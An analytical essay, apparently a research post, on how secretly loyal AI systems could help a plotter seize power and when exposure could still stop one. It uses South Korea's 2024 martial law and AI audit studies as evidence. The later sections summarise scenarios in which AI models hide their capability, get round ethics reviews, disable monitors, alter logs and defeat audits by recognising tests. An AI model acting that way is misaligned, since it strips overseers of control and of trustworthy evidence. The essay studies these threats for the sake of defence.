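Colonel Cho Sung-hyun became known for telling his men not to cross a bridge on the way to parliament, and I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* praises him for it. In August 2026 a special prosecution team charged him with taking part in the insurrection, although an earlier special counsel had chosen not to prosecute him. The team says he had sent troops with batons towards parliament, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. His lawyers reply that he thought it was a counter-terrorism drill and held his men back on purpose.

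The courts took much longer than parliament. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, suspending him from office, and the Constitutional Court removed him 111 days later, on 4 April 2025 (Hong, 2025, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). On 19 February 2026, a Seoul court found that he had meant to paralyse the Assembly and sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). The investigation and trial had taken more than 14 months (Verfassungsblog, 2026, *The Price of Constitutional Subversion*). Yoon still says that his declaration of martial law was only a warning to the opposition. An appeals court will give its ruling on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*).

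By December 2026, South Korean prosecutors had charged 75 people, 56 of them with insurrection offences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted* (2026). Five senior commanders had received prison sentences of nine to 18 years in their first trials. The Supreme Court ruled in November that the declaration of martial law was unconstitutional beyond doubt, but that courts must examine each defendant's intent separately.

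### If the soldiers had been machines

An automated air controller that obeyed Yoon would have changed the outcome without using any weapons, because it would have admitted the helicopters at the first request. If the soldiers had done everything 40 minutes earlier, they would have broken into the National Assembly at about 11:44 p.m., before enough lawmakers had arrived to vote.

The troops sent to South Korea's National Assembly in December 2024 could have blocked the vote to lift martial law without emptying the chamber. The motion needed 151 votes and 190 members voted for it, so keeping out 40 of them would have left it one vote short. Human soldiers found even this hard. When a party spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, he backed away. Shame would not have deterred an obedient machine, and it would have stayed in the building after the vote, when the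 soldiers left.

Machines also need clear orders. According to a retired general cited by The Diplomat, field commanders received only broad directives, such as to occupy the National Assembly, with no rules of engagement. Given such orders, a machine designed to be cautious might have let people walk into the building. Yoon's operation was hurried and badly planned, so it is a poor guide to what a plotter could do if an advanced AI wrote detailed orders in advance.

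Well-designed machines could also have protected parliament better than the soldiers did. Their designers could have programmed them never to keep lawmakers out of their own chamber, whoever gave the order. The machines could have followed that rule without deciding whether martial law was legal, a question that took the Constitutional Court 111 days. Cameras and a list of members would be enough to apply it, although a plotter could forge the footage or the list.

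Yoon used human troops, and his attempt had not reached the point of no return even when they were inside the National Assembly building. If he had used machines loyal to him, it could have passed that point before he declared martial law on television, and a leak in November 2024, the month before, might have been the last that could help stop him.

### Loyalists and empty seats

Davidson described an executive coup to Filan as a process in which a head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to gather power for himself. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's majority in parliament enlarged Venezuela's supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats. Montesinos had to keep bribing his judges in Peru, but a ruler doesn't need to bribe judges who already agree with him.

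Empty seats can work as well as loyalists. South Korea's Constitutional Court has nine seats, and removing a president takes six votes. A president is therefore safe whenever

loyal judges + empty seats ≥ 4

Three seats on South Korea's Constitutional Court were empty when the Assembly impeached Yoon, so a single loyal judge could have saved him. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to fill them, according to ABC News' *South Korean court overturns impeachment of Prime Minister*. Four justices later found his failure to appoint the Assembly's nominees unconstitutional, JURIST's *South Korea Constitutional Court reinstates impeached prime minister Han as acting president* (2025) reports. Han's successor filled two of the seats, which raised the number of loyal judges Yoon needed to three, but all eight judges voted to remove him. Two of them were due to retire two weeks after the ruling,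 and if the court had waited until then, one loyal judge would again have been enough to save him.

Outsiders cannot easily tell when a government is capturing a court, since every government prefers judges who share its views. In December 2026 the Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *Two years after martial law* accused South Korea's new ruling party, which had led the vote against martial law, of threatening judicial independence by pursuing the chief justice's impeachment. The accusation came after the Supreme Court had overturned some of Han's convictions. Leaked minutes of a plan to pack a court would rarely settle such an argument, because the appointments are already public and each side explains them differently.

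### Acting within emergency powers

Yoon had a constitutional power to declare martial law, so his opponents had to show that he had misused it. The Constitutional Court held that a crisis must actually exist, and that a president's belief that there is one is not enough. A ruler can also try to create a real crisis. Yoon is appealing a 30-year sentence on charges that he ordered drone flights to raise tension with North Korea and create grounds for martial law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). His lawyers say the flights were a response to the North's balloons full of rubbish.

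A legislature's power to end an emergency depends on the voting rule. The US Congress can pass a resolution to end a national emergency, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of each house. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of two thirds. In South Korea, a majority of the National Assembly can end martial law. Proof that a president had faked a crisis could therefore end the emergency the same night in Seoul but leave it in force in Washington if a little over a third of one chamber stood by him.

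Forethought expects advanced AI to help a plotter find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. The AI could work through thousands of combinations of statutes overnight and suggest the one that gives judges the least to object to. In another of Forethought's illustrations, a popular president replaces officials with AI systems that put his directives first, and he pressures the judiciary into allowing it.

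### Finishing before the ruling

The dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in 2025 is evidence about how quickly legal remedies work, although it was not a coup. An elected president acted openly and claimed the legal authority to do so, and higher courts sided with him on several points.

President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid on 20 January 2025. In early February, officials closed USAID's headquarters, cut many employees off from their computers and announced that they would put nearly all staff on leave. Elon Musk, who led the president's cost-cutting effort, wrote that he had spent the weekend "feeding USAID into the wood chipper".

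Employees, contractors and aid groups argued that Congress had created the agency by statute and appropriated money for it, so the president could not abolish it or refuse to spend the money. The government answered that the president has wide discretion in foreign affairs and was reviewing aid for waste. It also said that employees and contractors should take their complaints to specialised tribunals.

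Judge Carl Nichols halted the forced leave on 7 February after the staff unions sued. Two weeks later he let it go ahead, largely because he thought the unions had to use the employment tribunals.

In the aid groups' case, Judge Amir Ali ordered the government on 13 February to lift the freeze. When most of the money didn't arrive, he gave it until the end of 26 February to pay about $2 billion for finished work. Chief Justice John Roberts paused that order just before the deadline, and on 5 March the Supreme Court let it stand by five votes to four, while telling Ali to clarify what the government had to pay. By then officials had cancelled most of the agency's contracts. On 10 March Ali ordered the government to pay for past work but did not revive the cancelled contracts.

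A group of USAID employees sued Musk in Maryland on 13 February. Judge Theodore Chuang ruled 33 days later that Musk and his team had probably violated the Constitution, and ordered them to restore current employees' access to email and other systems. An appeals court suspended the order after ten days because it thought officials with proper authority had probably approved the steps taken against the agency. The same day, the State Department told Congress that it would take over what remained of USAID, which stopped running aid programmes on 1 July.

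The dispute over unspent money came even closer to a deadline. In August an appeals court ruled that the aid groups could not sue on the constitutional ground that Ali had accepted. In early September he relied on a different ground to order the government to spend funds due to expire at the end of the month. On 26 September, with four days left, the Supreme Court allowed the government to withhold $4 billion of that money. The Court described this as a preliminary view, not a final decision on the merits, but a later ruling for the aid groups would have done little to help clinics that had already closed.

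The courts got contractors paid for much of their past work but did not bring back the agency, most of its staff or most of its programmes. The judges were arguably too slow, but courts move slowly partly to avoid blocking policies that a government is entitled to pursue. The government could argue that quicker and firmer orders would have done that here, since higher courts suspended or overturned several of the early ones.

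A plotter could exploit the courts' caution by taking the steps that are hardest to undo first. Years later, a court can still order a ministry to repay money, but it can't easily reassemble a team of inspectors who have found other jobs, or recover a model that someone copied abroad while the court was deciding whether the plaintiffs had standing.

### Ignoring the ruling

In 1952 a South Korean president ignored the Assembly's vote to lift martial law, according to I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. The Assembly had no more physical force behind its 2024 vote to lift martial law, but that vote succeeded because soldiers, police and officials treated it as binding.

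Yoon's arrest shows how much enforcing a warrant can depend on the suspect's guards. The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest* (2026) reports that his security service used barricades to block investigators who came to his residence with a warrant in early January 2025. The investigators left without him and returned on 15 January with far more police. This time most of the guards stood aside, and the investigators took him away. He is now serving seven years, partly for the obstruction. Guards can think about their own trials, which may be why so many of them chose not to fight, but machines loyal to him would have kept blocking the investigators.

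A ruler who openly disobeys his country's highest court makes it common knowledge that he has put himself above the law, and gives the whole country a single moment at which to react. Quieter methods avoid this, so he is likely to leave open defiance until last, when he no longer needs many people to obey him.

### Advice from the plotter's systems

The plotter may not need to defy a court if she can influence how it reasons. Lawyers, clerks and judges already use AI for research and drafting. In October 2025 two American federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to prepare rulings containing serious errors, including invented quotations. People caught those errors because they were crude. A model secretly loyal to the plotter could bias a ruling in ways that are harder to notice, such as leaving out one precedent that helps her opponents or slightly exaggerating a real doubt about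 their standing to sue.

Slightly slanted advice can have a large effect on a court's rulings if it reaches every judge. Suppose nine judges decide independently, and each has a 60% chance of voting to halt a delivery. A majority will then halt it about 73% of the time. If slanted advice lowers each judge's chance to 50%, a majority will halt it only 50% of the time, a gain of 23 percentage points for the plotter. Each judge would still sincerely say that the decision was her own.

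Judges, the ministry's lawyers who decide whether to obey or appeal, and the regulator who decides whether the developer broke the rules may all be asking the same model for advice. Deliberately bad advice is harder to detect than a bribe because it looks like an ordinary mistake and involves no payment or second person who knows about it. But written advice leaves a record, and a court can put the same question to a rival company's model or a librarian. If the answers differ on something important, a person should review them. This might take an afternoon, and it would help most before the first ruling, since judges are reluctant to reopen a case they have decided.

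### Why a self-coup has no single date

Davidson told Filan that an executive coup is a much fuzzier concept than a military coup, though observers might agree near the end of one that it has happened. A ruler might appoint a judge, move an agency under his own office months later and buy a new command system the following year. Each step would appear in the official gazette and have a respectable precedent.

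Suppose that parliament, the courts and the public together have a 90% chance of removing a president, and that each of ten steps lowers that chance by eight percentage points. If the opposition would call a general strike only over a single loss of 20 points, its leaders can reasonably decide at each step that a strike isn't justified, and they never call one even though the chance falls to 10%.

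This also shows a limit of V(t), the value of exposure. When every step is public, there is no secret to expose, so V(t) is close to zero from the start. That would wrongly put the point of no return on the first day, when the chance of removing the president is still 90%. For the public part of a self-coup, it is better to ask how the chance of success depends on when people start to resist.

V(t) still applies to whatever the president hides, such as a faked emergency or an undisclosed loyalty in the command system. A recording of him explaining the purpose of the ten steps would tell the public little about the steps themselves, but it could raise the chance of stopping him, because people could react to the whole plan instead of arguing about the latest appointment. Yoon helped his opponents by announcing the decisive step himself. A president who had spent three years automating the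 army might never make such an announcement.

### Who could halt an AI developer within days?

The European Commission has had the broadest regulatory powers since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer sees the preliminary findings and can respond before the Commission imposes a fine, and it can then challenge the fine in court.

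Enforcement under the EU AI Act is not designed to work within days. The Act also excludes systems built only for military use, so it would not cover disloyal AI in an army's vehicles. The European Commission has no police power in the United States, so if an American developer refused to comply, European customers might lose access to the model while copies in America kept running.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, which could help expose a plot. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no one the power to shut a model down. Its list of catastrophic risks includes a model that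 evades its developer's control, but a model secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive may not fit that description.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require reports within 72 hours and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The final version dropped a provision that would have barred developers from releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits six technology companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A board committee could act faster than any court, legislature or regulator if it were independent and the company's chief executive still needed people to carry out her orders.

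Ordinary criminal law is quicker than any of the AI rules. An American federal judge can approve a search warrant by telephone, and agents with probable cause to suspect a crime could seize servers the same day. But seditious conspiracy requires at least two people, so a chief executive whose only accomplices were AI systems might not be guilty of it. Prosecutors would probably charge another offence, such as deliberately making defective equipment for the army.

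So federal agents could halt a developer within days, provided that the evidence is good, a judge signs a warrant and the agents can take control of the computers. But federal agents and prosecutors answer to the president, so they are unlikely to act if he is the plotter. State prosecutors don't, and one could send state police to a data centre with a state judge's warrant. The president's lawyers would ask a federal court to stop the search, and he might send federal officers, or machines, to guard the building in the meantime.

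## AI systems that stay loyal to the plotters after exposure

Suppose the state police enter the data centre, arrest the head of the AI developer, revoke her passwords and keep her away from telephones. The models her company sold to the army and the ministries are still running, and any loyalty she gave them is still there. A secretly loyal model won't change sides when she loses, as an officer might. It could go on advising ministers to release her, leave evidence out of the prosecutors' files or pass control of army vehicles to one of her allies.

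Engineers can know that a model is disloyal without knowing how to repair it. In ordinary software, a programmer can find and delete the malicious lines, but a frontier model has no such lines because it learns its behaviour from training data, as Banerjee and Aarne explain in *AI Integrity* (2026). Training produces billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can reliably identify a loyalty by inspecting them. More training may not remove the loyalty either. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which hidden behaviours survived safety training, and it lists as an open question whether anyone can remove a loyalty without knowing what triggers it.

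### How a loyalty could pass to later models

If each loyal model can make its successor loyal, as Forethought argues, the plotter may not need her passwords after making the first model loyal. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests that passing on the loyalty could itself be part of a model's hidden goal. Arresting the plotter would then not stop the process. Forethought expects this kind of self-propagating loyalty to become potentially catastrophic once AI is as good as human experts at AI research.

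Developers have already handed much of the work of building AI to AI systems. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the leading companies. They worry about a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the faults of the one that built it. They mean accidental faults, but a deliberate one, such as loyalty to the plotters, could presumably spread in the same way. People at these companies still set the general direction of research and decide which models to release, so they could still stop a fault from being passed on.

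The loyalty could also be lost without anyone intervening, as each generation of AI passes it to the next. If each generation has a 90% chance of passing it on intact, the chance that it survives five transfers is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A capable model might check its work and try again after a failure, which would raise that chance. But any such number is a guess, because nobody has yet demonstrated even one transfer of a broad loyalty this way.

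### What a government would have to do

In a story set in 2028, Banerjee and Aarne imagine that a foreign intelligence service corrupts a coding model, which then writes software for banks, defence contractors and government agencies. Researchers at the developer find out nine months later. By then the model has written nearly all new code, so every system updated in that time is suspect, and the government and industry end up rewriting years of work.

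That may be too gloomy, since engineers could test the most important code first and keep what passed. But a government that discovered a secret loyalty would likewise have to deal with everything the disloyal model had helped to make, including other models.

Investigators would first have to work out which models are affected. They would need to know which models wrote the code for each successor, produced its training data or graded its answers. They could trace this through logs that nobody can alter. Forethought wants developers to record all training data in this way, but suspects that they currently do little more than audit the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior executives can often override security controls, so the plotter may also have been able to edit the records. Without reliable records, investigators would have to suspect every model the company had trained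 since the earliest date the plotter could have begun.

Even good logs may be too long for people to read. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's published figures that agents on the company's most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and that staff read about 50 of them. Nine months of logs would contain two to four billion transcripts, and investigators would need another company's AI to search them.

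The government would then have to stop relying on the affected models, which it could do only if something else could take over before essential services failed. If the models handle a ministry's email, officials should not use that email to send plans for switching them off. A newspaper report of the plot may also reach the models as soon as it reaches the minister, so officials should cancel the models' access to weapons, payments and other computers before announcing anything.

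Even a willing developer may need hours to stop its own agents. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the run. A disloyal model with administrator access could do a lot in that time. If the army's vehicles accept orders only through the suspect models, cancelling access may also disable the vehicles.

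Next, the government would need a version of the model from before the tampering. Developers routinely save copies during training, so one may exist. Engineers can check that nobody has changed it since by computing a checksum, a short number that changes if any part of the file does, and comparing it with one recorded when the copy was saved. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing saved models so that nobody can secretly swap in a different one.

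A matching checksum proves only that the file hasn't changed since the checksum was recorded. If the model was already loyal to the plotter by then, the checksum will still match, so investigators also need to know when the tampering began. If they know only that it happened between January and June, they have to go back to a model from before January, and may give up five months of progress unnecessarily. If the plotter deleted the old copies or tampered with the first model capable of doing the work, they have no clean version to go back to.

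An old model will eventually be too weak, particularly against foreign armies with newer ones, so someone would have to train a replacement. The engineers would need a clean starting point, enough chips, and training data that no suspect model had written or selected. Checking the data for anything disloyal would not be enough, because in experiments cited in the research agenda, traits passed from one model to another through data that looked harmless.

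Engineers might instead try to train the loyalty out of the existing model, which would be quicker. They would have the advantage of moving last. The plotter chose what to put into the model before she knew how they would respond, and she can't adjust it after her arrest. Forethought says moving last could help defenders, but leaves open whether they could then remove a loyalty without knowing its trigger. They would lose the advantage if disloyal AI did the retraining, because the plotter's side would then move last. By then, AI may have been doing this work for so long that the company has few engineers left who could do it without AI.

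Finally, someone has to check the new model with tools that the suspect systems did not build. A monitoring model from the same company may have the same loyalty, and even an honest one may share the suspect model's blind spots. The research agenda therefore recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from an independent source. Auditors will also need access, and Forethought proposes giving them the weights, the training data, the code that produced both, the history of changes to that code, and other relevant logs. Even then, the auditors may fail if their own AI is much weaker than the plotters'.

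A government could test its auditors by mixing a few models with known loyalties in among the suspect ones. The US Transportation Security Administration does something similar when it projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see how many its officers spot, and Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws in the work of AI agents for the same purpose. If the auditors missed half of the planted loyalties, their verdicts on the suspect models would be unreliable.

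### What auditors can find

Researchers have run this kind of test on a small scale, in 2025 mainly as games in which one group hid something in a model and teams of human auditors looked for it. In one game, three of four teams found a hidden objective. In another, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. A team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

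In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that can start afresh each time. They made 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One of the behaviours was a secret loyalty, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. An examination counted as a success if any guess was right.

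The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write varied opening texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The success rate averaged only 22.2% across all the tools for the hardest group, where no tool beat conversation by more than about two percentage points. Tools that examine a model's internal workings helped with some of the easier models, but on average they made the investigator slightly worse on the harder ones.

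These numbers could be too low or too high. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better. But researchers added the hidden behaviours to a finished model, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may make them easier to find than behaviours that developed throughout training. A plotter would also try harder than researchers do to defeat the audit. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish companies' released models from models that researchers deliberately made misaligned.

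### What exposure tells the auditors

The investigator in AuditBench was much better at checking a suspicion than at thinking of the right one. For example, some of the models were sceptical about laws regulating AI. In the version that was easiest to audit, the investigator discovered this in one of 16 attempts through conversation alone, and in up to 15 of 16 with tools that drew attention to the subject.

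Exposure can show auditors whom a model might be serving. Before a leak, they have to consider every politician, company and foreign government. If a leaked log names the chief executive, they can concentrate on her. They can ask the model to assess a lawsuit against her, then replace only her name with another chief executive's and compare the answers. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* likewise argues that a loyalty to a particular person gives defenders a starting point that they lack when a model is accidentally misaligned.

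Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only question a model detected its secret loyalty more often when they knew whom it served, but still did poorly overall. Checks of the training data worked better. If the same is true of larger models, a log that leads investigators to the training records may be more useful than one that only names the plotter.

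A false lead could also waste the auditors' time. One tool in AuditBench was supposed to make models more honest, but it often made them confess to faults they didn't have. The investigator followed up the false confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. A plotter could try something similar by leaking a forged log with a rival's name in it.

An invented example shows what an imperfect audit can do after a leak. Suppose an audit catches half of all disloyal models and wrongly accuses 5% of loyal ones. If only one model in 100 is disloyal, a model that fails the audit has about a 9% chance of being disloyal, because most of the accusations are false. Now suppose that a leaked log makes it 50% likely that a particular model is disloyal. If that model fails the audit, the chance becomes

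(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.91

An audit result that officials could reasonably have ignored before the leak is now strong evidence. But if the model passes, the chance that it is disloyal is still

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.34

A one-in-three chance of disloyalty is far too high for a model in charge of an army. To bring the risk below 1%, the audit would have to catch more than 99% of disloyal models. Passing eight audits like this one would also be enough if their errors were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, since a model that can evade a tool once can probably evade it again. So even a mediocre audit can help justify taking a model out of service after a leak, but putting one back requires a much better audit, or an old copy and records that show where it came from.

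### Testing old models years later

Davidson pointed out in his AXRP interview that auditing tools will improve, and that a plotter can't know by how much. In his example, OpenAI gives a secret loyalty to a future model, GPT-7. Five years later, someone might invent a new test, run it on a stored copy of the weights and discover what the company had done. The plotter would therefore want to prevent anyone from testing the weights without her permission. She would also have to worry about records of the training data, which she might not be able to delete completely, and about employees with better tools than outsiders have. Davidson thinks that for much of the period of rapid AI progress, a company considering this might conclude that it would probably get caught. A president who openly demands loyal machines doesn't run this risk, because the loyalty isn't secret.

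The opposing view is that the tampering itself is the point of no return. If every later model inherits the loyalty, and those models write the code, run the audits and keep the archives, then a stored copy is of little use, because systems loyal to the plotter control all the tools for testing it. Davidson himself expects that superintelligent systems would eventually avoid discovery. They might also make the plotter powerful so quickly that a new test five years later would come too late to stop the plotter.

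Later testing is a greater risk to a plotter the longer she needs to become entrenched. Suppose that each year someone has a 20% chance of finding the loyalty in a stored model. If she needs two years, the chance that the loyalty stays secret that long is 0.8², or 64%. It falls to about 33% if she needs five years and about 11% if she needs ten.

The claim that a plotter can't be stopped once she has secretly made AI systems loyal to her seems too strong, at least for the AI of late 2026. It holds only if the loyalty survives every transfer and no clean copy, record or independent auditor remains. Outsiders can already use rival companies' models and open-weight models, which the plotter didn't build, though a rival that had trained its models on her models' output couldn't be sure they were free of the loyalty. Exposure can still stop her as long as investigators can find the loyalty, fall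 back on a clean model and regain control of the equipment before she is entrenched. She reaches the point of no return when one of these becomes permanently impossible. This could happen without anyone outside the company noticing, for example when someone deletes the last clean copy.

A government could make that deletion harder by requiring developers to deposit copies of their models and training records at an institution that their executives don't control. That would also help deter a plotter who expects tests to improve, because she couldn't later destroy the evidence. But each additional copy would give foreign intelligence services another chance to steal the model, and the institution would have to protect its copies from the president too. It could reduce the danger by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among several courts, which would have to agree to any audit. The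 courts would then have to assemble the key quickly enough for an audit to be useful in a crisis.

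## Where published scenarios place the point of no return

Published scenarios that follow a covert AI power grab from beginning to end differ on when it becomes too late to stop. In the most detailed one, it is too late once the head of a company has secretly retrained his AI systems, more than a year before any of them helps to build a weapon. In another, the plotter can still be stopped until his machines have spread through the army.

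The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early form of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), but in his version the AI is plotting for itself. It first prepares covertly, hiding how capable it has become and acting docile so that its programmers leave it running. Once it is strong enough to do without secrecy, it carries out its plan openly. Human plotters, such as a chief executive who has secretly taken control of a country, may stay hidden even after they could safely reveal themselves.

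Stix and colleagues give a more recent example of covert preparation. A company tells an AI system to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers trust it with more resources and more freedom. When ethics reviews and lawyers slow it down, it learns to get round them because that works. Eventually it runs hidden projects of its own, and by the time anyone finds out, millions of copies may be at work across the company and its partners. In their version where people seize power, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model. Stix and colleagues say only that the threat could become concrete "at some point along this trajectory", without specifying when.

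### The scenarios side by side

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is the only scenario with human plotters that has a detailed calendar. It takes its timetable and its fictional company, OpenBrain, from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. *AI 2027* has two endings. In the "race" ending, AI systems wipe out humanity, and in the "slowdown" ending, the government steps in. Forethought's report on coups contains five very short stories about a project head called Reeves, a president who hacks his own army, a company that builds drones, a self-coup, and a group of officers.

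| Story | When the plotters no longer need secrecy | Time since the first incriminating step | Checks already lost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reeves's loyal weapons | Machines loyal to him are widespread in the army | Several generations of models | Human researchers, outside auditors | Nobody outside the project can find the loyalty |
| President hacks military AI | He controls or has disabled enough robots | Days or weeks | Human soldiers, rival AI projects | A huge lead in hacking |
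| Company makes drones | The drones are ready to strike | Days or weeks | The company's own staff, competitors | Factories can switch products quickly and unseen |
| Self-coup | Public opinion protects him | Probably years | Opposition parties, courts, legislature | AI is extremely good at persuasion |
| Officers and the AI adviser | Other officers believe the coup has won | Hours or days | Independent military advice | Officers trust one AI and don't check |
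| OpenBrain's chief executive | His AI systems are loyal to him (August 2027) | One month | Human staff and AI monitors | Developers can give AI goals that nobody else can check |
| Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | Never | No human plot | Rival AI projects | A committee votes to slow down |

Forethought gives no dates apart from 2030, when Reeves's project begins, so the durations for its five stories are guesses based on their plots.

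### Loyal weapons and converted factories

In Forethought's story about Dr Nathan Reeves, the US government puts all frontier AI development under one authority, Project Prometheus, in 2030 and chooses Reeves to lead it. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Then he fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, and his AI adviser suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect the secret loyalty, because nobody else has AI nearly as good. Soon the army has drones, tanks and communication networks that obey Reeves, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House.

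Until those machines arrive, Reeves has no force of his own, and a leaked order could get him dismissed. Forethought argues that once loyal systems are widespread in the army, the person they serve can order a coup at any time. The point of no return therefore falls during deployment, perhaps early if a tenth of the army is enough to carry out a coup while the rest does nothing.

Reeves also depends on running the only frontier project in the country. If a rival project had similar abilities, someone could test his systems with AI that he had never touched. A single national project is plausible. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, and that the president might be able to create one under the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents compel private companies to serve national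 defence.

In Forethought's drone story, a chief executive's company automates its own research, replaces all its employees, invents years' worth of technology in months and builds a vast base of factories and general-purpose robots. None of this need be illegal, and he has no machines in the military and no secret loyalty to hide. When the government tries to break the company up as a monopoly, he orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones to neutralise key officials. The first incriminating step may come only weeks before the strike, so a ministry that needs six weeks to respond has almost no chance, even if someone leaks the order within the hour.

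The story depends on how quickly the factories can change over. During the Second World War, the United States took three years to go from making no bombers to making one an hour, a precedent that TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) gives for the robot factories in *AI 2027*. Nobody could have hidden a conversion that slow. But small drones are much simpler than bombers, and robots that already make similar products might only need new instructions. Forethought therefore wants officials to judge a factory by what it could make, whatever its owner says it is for, which would let them act before there was a plot to expose.

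### Strikes that take hours

In the hacking story, the government has again centralised AI, and only a few senior officials, including the president, can use its best cyber capabilities. Robots have been replacing human soldiers. When the legislature opposes the president's plans, he hacks a wide range of military systems at once, disables some and uses the others to impose martial law.

Someone has to find the flaws before the attack, which could take weeks and leave records. But honest defenders also have to find flaws before they can repair them, as Forethought points out in its proposed rules for cyber tools. If a staff member leaked the search in March, the president's spokesman could truthfully say that the army's robots badly needed checking. By the time the evidence showed that the search had another purpose, the attack might already have started.

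In Forethought's story of a military coup, officers hack an AI system that advises the army on strategy. Most personnel use this system because it is better than the army's other AI advisers. The hacked system tells them all at the same moment that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. The plotters then occupy the key buildings without serious opposition.

This story probably ends before the point of no return. The soldiers are still human, and they stand aside because each wrongly believes that the others support the coup. A general who called ten colleagues that evening might discover that nine of them had never supported it. Exposing the fraud could still bring down the new government the next morning, much as Yeltsin's broadcasts helped defeat the Moscow plotters in 1991. The officers would therefore have to keep the fraud secret after the takeover, until they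 had replaced their colleagues or made them accomplices.

In Forethought's self-coup scenario, no single event decides the outcome. A head of state puts frontier AI under a new agency, keeps its best capabilities for himself, wins landslides with finely tuned messages, and uses surveillance and selective lawsuits against his opponents. He then stages a cyberattack on vital infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Proof that he staged the attack might ruin him early on, but by the end he has so much influence over public opinion that he can dissolve the legislature without meaningful opposition. Forethought doesn't say when he gained enough influence to do this. Readers who doubt that AI could help him win landslides also have little reason to accept the rest of the scenario.

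### The tampering of August 2027

By July 2027, OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers, all better than human ones. Its chief executive thinks the government will soon panic and push him aside. He doesn't dare ask his engineers for help with what might be treason, so he consults a version of Agent-3, the company's leading model, that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. It tells him that copies of Agent-3 could make all of OpenBrain's AI loyal to him if someone switched off some AI monitors, altered some logs and gave it access to the right computers. The biggest obstacle would be those monitors, which patrol the company's systems for spies and would alert human staff.

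In August he gives the order. Chinese spies have recently been found at the company, so he pretends to investigate insiders and gets a few submissive employees to grant the remaining permissions. Copies of Agent-3 then train the company's models on corrupted data, so the next model, Agent-4, is secretly loyal to him from the start. The AI Futures Project calls this an "essentially winning position".

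A footnote to that phrase gives two other ways to plant a loyalty. The chief executive could edit the model spec, the document that sets out how the AI should behave, so that conflicts between its rules are resolved in his favour, and publish only a summary that leaves this out. Or he could use subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preferences from harmless-looking data, provided both come from the same base model. These methods make successful tampering easier to believe, but the footnote gives no argument that tampering decides the outcome, so support for that claim has to come from what happens next in the story.

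Later in 2027 the president creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company representatives. The chief executive loses his special access and becomes one voter among several, but this makes no difference because Agent-4 is loyal to him. It frightens the other members out of grabbing power for themselves and makes its successor, Agent-5, loyal to him too. In early 2028, Agent-5 and the committee persuade the government to give OpenBrain its American rivals' computers. The rival chief executives insist on having their own AI audit Agent-5, but Agent-5 recognises the tests, disguises its internal workings and hacks the testing equipment. Officials dismiss the rivals' remaining complaints as envy.

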